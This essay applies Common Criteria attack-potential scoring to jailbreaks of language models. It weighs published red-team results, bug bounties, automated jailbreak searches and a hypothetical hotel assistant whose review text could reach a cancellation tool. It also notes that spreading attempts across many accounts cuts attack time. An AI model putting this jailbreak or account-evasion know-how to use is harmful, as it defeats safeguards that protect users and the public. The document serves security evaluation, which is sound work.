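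Scoring these attacks requires assuming that they needed only public knowledge, unlimited access and standard equipment. The later attack then scores 6, or 7 if the work was spread over more than a day. The earlier one scores at most 6, and perhaps 0, because a layman might have been able to use a weakness that was already public. Both attacks rate as Basic. The later attack took roughly 40 times as much expert effort, but this adds at most one point, for elapsed time.

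The improvement may still matter to the public. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than an expert to develop an attack like the second one. It also cautions that a model's compliance doesn't show whether the information it gives is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

The assumption about knowledge could change the rating. OpenAI gave the UK testers non-public tools and design details for some of their joint work, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). If the seven-hour attack had needed such sensitive information, it would have earned 7 more points, for a total of 13 or 14, right on the boundary between Enhanced-Basic and Moderate. But the Common Criteria Maintenance Board tells evaluators to score the least demanding combination of resources that works, so testers with inside knowledge should check whether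 their attack would also work without it.

The time an attack takes also depends on what the attacker asks for. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) of the UK institute puts the time for one model at about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A single score for that model would hide the difference, and the attack-potential table hides it too, because it scores all times under a day the same.

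Later systems haven't clearly moved out of the Basic band. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account of OpenAI's system card, says the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release in 2026, and developed some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced those attacks and blocked them before release, so any score applies to the tested versions, not the one customers received.

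Anthropic has invited the public to attack its classifiers, which are separate models that screen messages and answers. It reported in early 2025 that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Common Criteria has no score for this result because evaluators score only attacks they can describe. In a public challenge in February 2025, more than 300 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours over about a week. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

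The successful universal jailbreak could score from 7 to 25. An expert (6 points) who succeeded within the week (1 point) would score 7, which makes the attack Basic. If one person had to put in all 3,700 hours, at 40 hours a week, the work would take almost two years. That is worth 19 points instead of 1, which raises the total to 25 and makes the attack Beyond High. The lower score ignores the hundreds of people who failed, while the higher score adds their time to the winner's. The lower score seems more appropriate for a safety test, because a real attacker can also benefit from a crowd. Still, the range shows that elapsed time means little when many people search at once.

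These are the resulting estimates, with every assumption marked:

| Attack | What the testers reported | What the score assumes | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, earlier system | An expert, 10 minutes, a known weakness | Public knowledge, unlimited access, standard equipment | 0–6 |
| UK AISI, later system | An expert, over seven hours, a new jailbreak | Public knowledge, unlimited access, standard equipment | 6–7 |
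| GPT-5.6 before release | Some jailbreaks within hours | Expert skill, public knowledge, unlimited access, standard equipment | 6–7 |
| Anthropic's 2025 challenge | About a week, 3,700 hours in total | Expert skill, public knowledge, unlimited access, standard equipment | 7–25 |

Some reports measure attacks in money, which Common Criteria has no factor for. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak four leading models reliably. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, and the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator could count $14,000 of queries as specialised equipment (4 points), which would bring a quick attack by an expert to 10 or 11 points, just inside the Enhanced-Basic band. But nobody found such an attack, so the $14,000 figure describes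 how far the testers searched.

OpenAI reports a much larger automated search for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. A thousand such chips would take about a month to do this. Few attackers could afford that much computing, but any particular jailbreak may need less. To score a jailbreak, OpenAI would have to report how much of the search was needed to find it.

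### The evidence behind the tests

An attack score shows how hard one successful attack was. The testers may have missed an easier one, depending on the evidence they had and how they used it.

| Evidence | Common Criteria | Published tests of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Security target | The vendor's claims and assumptions, which the public can read | Usually the testers' own list of forbidden requests, and sometimes the vendor's rules |
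| Design description | Interfaces, design and security architecture from level 2 | Public summaries, with more detail for a few government testers |
| Implementation | Part of it from level 3, all of it from level 4 | Weights for open models, and usually only the finished service for closed ones |
| Methodical plan | A plan covering all the design evidence at levels 4 and 5 | Usually a list of attacks or harm categories |
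| Independent repetition | Repeatable tests, which a national scheme reviews | Some public tools and benchmarks, but often no public record of the strongest attacks |

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. This is far more attack testing than a level 1 evaluation requires. But it can't replace the design evidence that evaluators receive at level 2, because even a large set of requests doesn't show how the safeguards work.

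The study has an advantage over many Common Criteria evaluations because its attack software, HackAgent, is open source, so other researchers can run the same procedure. They may get different results if Anthropic has changed the service.

The closest thing to a security target is a vendor's statement of what its safeguards should block. Anthropic lists high-risk cyber activities that it expects Fable 5 to block, including penetration testing, even though security professionals do this work legitimately. Testers can check this rule, but a more useful one would allow authorised testing and block everything else. They couldn't check that rule until the vendor specified how the system would determine who is asking and whether they have permission.

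An evaluator also needs to know which parts of the system are supposed to enforce the rule. For Fable 5, Anthropic uses classifiers that detect cyber requests and pass them to the less capable Opus 4.8, so someone who thinks they have broken Fable 5 may be reading an answer from Opus 4.8. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher publicly claimed a jailbreak, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the examples and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. An independent evaluator with the full logs could check which model produced each example, but deciding whether the rest count as a jailbreak requires an agreed definition of success, which a security target should contain.

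Attacks are also hard to repeat independently when their details are dangerous. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board expects a successful search to produce step-by-step instructions that work on another copy of the product. A laboratory can share these confidentially with the vendor and the scheme. Language model testers could do the same, and a second team could reproduce the attack before anyone accepts the score. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again, which is useful, although the company is checking its own product.

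### What could replace the source code

Evaluators value source code because it determines what a program does and people can read it. A model's weights also determine what it does, but people can't read them. An evaluator with the weights can run the model, measure its internal activity and search for attacks using gradients, but can't find a missing check by reading, because the weights contain no line that checks whether a request is allowed.

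Training data and code give an evaluator some of the information that the weights lack, including what the developers tried to teach the model, which kinds of attack they included and what they left out. UK AISI has seen early evidence that removing certain harmful sources from the training data can prevent a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving harmless ones, though it remains unclear how well this works in practice. An evaluator could inspect the data to check whether a developer had removed those sources. Even with all the training data, however, an evaluator can't predict exactly how the finished model will respond to a new message.

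For a language model, the nearest equivalent to an implementation representation would therefore be the weights, the training data and code, records of how the developers selected the final version, and the source code of the surrounding software. With these, evaluators could search much more deeply than with access to the finished service alone. But they couldn't trace a rule from the design to the code that enforces it, which methodical analysis usually relies on.

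The argument does work for the surrounding software. The hotel's evaluators could list every source of text that reaches the assistant and every tool it can use, then trace each path from a source to a tool. If they found that review text could reach the cancellation tool, they would check the code that decides whether the tool may run. The list would show how much of the design they had covered, regardless of how many reviews they had tried.

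### Requirements without a complete list

Patel argues that protection profiles work because their requirements form lists. For example, an evaluator can try each encryption option that a network gateway is claimed to support. This approach does not work for a learned model because its behaviour does not form a list, and researchers discover many of its characteristic failures only after it is built. Patel considers it an open question what a security requirement for a classifier should be, or how a standard test could check it.

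A requirement could be that the model refuses at least 99% of a published set of requests. Anyone could test this, but a developer could meet it without improving how the model responds to different wording. A requirement that the model never reveal dangerous biological information is closer to what the public wants, but nobody can test every way of asking, and people may disagree about which information is dangerous.

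Results vary even within a single category. UK AISI found that models answered some malicious requests directly, without any jailbreak, but strongly resisted others. A security target would have to specify whether a model fails the whole category if it readily answers one malicious request. Under Common Criteria, a product with one easily exploitable weakness fails, which suggests that the model should too. This may be too strict for a vague category, where testers can nearly always find a borderline request that the model answers.

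### Random answers and banned accounts

Random behaviour is a smaller obstacle than it seems. The pass-number example in the methodology already turns a chance of success into an average time, and the same calculation works for a model. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, and an attacker can make *r* attempts a day, the average time to a success is

1 / (*p* · *r*) days.

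Suppose one attempt in 100,000 gets the hotel assistant to reveal a staff rate. A layman who can send one message a minute would need 69 days on average, which scores 10 points and rates the attack Enhanced-Basic. With 100 accounts, the average drops to 17 hours and the score to 0. The model is equally resistant in both cases, so the score depends on whether the service can stop an attacker from using many accounts.

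Account bans resemble the loss of chips in hardware testing. When an attack tends to destroy a chip, evaluators count how many chips the attacker would need. If the number is 100 or more, they rate the window of opportunity "difficult", which is worth 10 points. If the hotel's provider bans an account after 50 suspicious messages, an attacker who needs 100,000 attempts will go through about 2,000 accounts, which an evaluator could treat like 2,000 ruined chips. That would overstate the difficulty of the attack if accounts are easy to open or buy, so testers would have to find out how hard they are to replace.

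Some providers restrict suspicious users without banning them. OpenAI says it treats accounts it considers higher-risk more conservatively with GPT-6 Astra, and that its safeguards are now better at connecting activity across conversations. An attacker's later attempts may therefore be harder than the first. The formula above doesn't account for this, and a tester whose account is exempt from these restrictions wouldn't observe it.

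ETSI wants security evaluations to end in a definite verdict, but allows an "indeterminate" result if the tester explains why. It also acknowledges that testing whether something is "secure" depends heavily on the attacker and the setting. For a language model, a sensible claim to test might be that an attacker with one ordinary account has less than a 5% chance of success within a month. Testers could pass or fail the system on that claim even though its answers vary randomly, provided their attacks were strong enough to represent that attacker.

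### Scores that expire

A certificate applies to one version, while AI companies change their models and filters often. Patel points out that a continuously updated product can change before a months-long evaluation ends, and that customers of an online service have no fixed configuration to install. The vendor could instead certify the process that produces new versions and have evaluators test samples, or certify a small, stable part of the system and let the rest change. Patel thinks that a certificate would lose part of its current meaning under either option, and that no scheme has a workable version of either.

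AI companies already do some of the work that the first option would require. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new automated attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but it was measured only on the attacks in that set. The UK institute's work on biological safeguards at OpenAI is also continuous, which suits these products better than a single evaluation before release.

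A new version of a model needs testing even when it is more capable. UK AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found little correlation (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into them.

As with conventional products, scores can also fall when someone publishes a tool. If the expert in the third hypothetical finding published one, a layman could repeat the attack in a day, and the score would drop from 15 to about 0 or 1.

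AI tools can reduce the expertise an attack requires even if nobody has published a finished attack. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Claudini* showed that AI agents can also develop attack algorithms. If a layman can get expert work from an agent that anyone can rent, the evaluator should probably not award 6 points for expertise, but score the attacker as a layman and the agent as standard equipment, for a total of 0 for the two factors. If only a few laboratories have an agent that good, it might count as bespoke equipment and earn 7 points. Evaluators would need to review these ratings whenever such agents became more capable or easier to get.

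### Adapting the scheme

Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), written with the French cybersecurity centre Campus Cyber, simplifies this kind of rating for AI. It rates time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access from 1 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy), then averages the five ratings. It calls the time criterion particularly fragile because attacks become quicker as AI use spreads, and advises organisations to adapt its ratings to their own circumstances.

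Averaging the ratings can hide a serious obstacle. An attack that takes a layman five months but is otherwise easy gets ratings of 1, 3, 3, 3 and 3. These average 2.6, which rounds to 3, the same as for an attack that takes an hour. The Common Criteria table gives the five-month attack 15 points and the one-hour attack none, so adding points better preserves the effect of a single large obstacle.

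The best reason to adapt Common Criteria to language models is that it requires testers to report facts they often leave out. To score an attack, they have to report how long it took and what expertise, information, access and equipment it required. The vendor also has to state its security claims in a security target. These details would help a buyer even without a certificate.

The scheme also suits much of the software around a model. The hotel could leave the model outside the target of evaluation, assume that an attacker completely controls what it writes, and claim that nobody can cancel a booking unless the cancellation software has checked the guest's password. Evaluators could examine that claim at any AVA_VAN level, and it could still hold after a model upgrade as long as the surrounding software stayed the same. That software would be a version of Patel's small, stable core. The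 password check wouldn't prevent the assistant from recommending the pancakes or giving dangerous advice, because the cancellation software doesn't control what the model says.

The case against certifying the model is that current ratings would be either uninformative or misleading. If the best-defended systems still have attacks in the Basic band, nearly every model would fail every level, and buyers couldn't use the ratings to tell which is better. A scheme could divide the first day of attack time into smaller steps, so that an attack taking seven hours scored more than one taking 10 minutes, and the Common Criteria Maintenance Board allows adjustments for particular technologies. But level 3 for a chatbot would then mean something different from level 3 for a smartcard, and buyers might not notice.

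A certificate could also give the impression of a deeper analysis than anyone has achieved. At levels 4 and 5, evaluators are supposed to examine the implementation methodically, and there is no accepted way to do this with a language model's billions of learned numbers. A long search that finds no attack is useful evidence, but it would be wrong to call it a level 5 analysis.

For now, evaluators would do better to apply the scheme's evidence requirements and effort factors to the whole system, and reserve its levels for the parts they can analyse. Testers could report the raw hours for each category of request beside any score. Buyers could then distinguish a category that took 10 minutes from one that took seven hours, and researchers could recalculate the scores if someone developed a better table.

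### Standards and outside auditors

The main European standard for AI security is still being drafted. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282) went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months later than planned, and its listed publication date is 12 January 2027. The standard is meant to support the cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, but developers of other AI systems may use it too.

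The draft covers when to test during a system's life, what to assume about an attacker's knowledge, how to carry out red-team testing and how to set acceptance criteria. It also covers how to document threats, vulnerabilities, security measures and tests. That documentation would give evaluators some of the material that Common Criteria puts in a security target. CEN-CENELEC says the draft doesn't guarantee protection against every attack, and it lets developers use alternative measures if they can justify them. That flexibility is reasonable while methods are changing quickly, but it may make results harder to compare between companies.

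If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. That presumption will be more useful to a hotel or its guests if the acceptance criteria state how much effort testers must make.

A 2025 ETSI specification links the AVA_VAN levels to the assurance ratings in the EU's Cybersecurity Act. For AI, it refers developers to another ETSI specification, AI Common Incident Expression, part of ETSI's work on securing AI. A common way of describing AI incidents could help evaluators search for known weaknesses, as they already do with databases of software flaws, but it wouldn't give them a method for finding new ones in a model.

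The UK AI Security Institute has concentrated on safeguards against misuse. It proposed principles for evaluating them in February 2025 and published an example safety case that May. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Like a security target, it requires the developer to connect each claim to evidence, but the developer can use several kinds of evidence and does not have to fit a fixed level. A reviewer must judge the whole argument, and two reviewers may reach different conclusions. In September 2025, the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far vulnerability disclosure methods could apply to ways of bypassing AI safeguards.

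Outside review should become more common in the United States because six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, but its value will depend on what the auditors examine.

Auditing a company's controls differs from evaluating a product's resistance to attack. An auditor might confirm that a company tests every new model, records the results and gives its safety team the power to delay a release. A Common Criteria evaluator would also try to break the model. If the auditors' work includes the attacks, they will need the access to repeat them and the expertise to design their own. They will also face the conflict of interest that Murdoch, Bond and Anderson described for laboratories, since each company will hire its own auditor.
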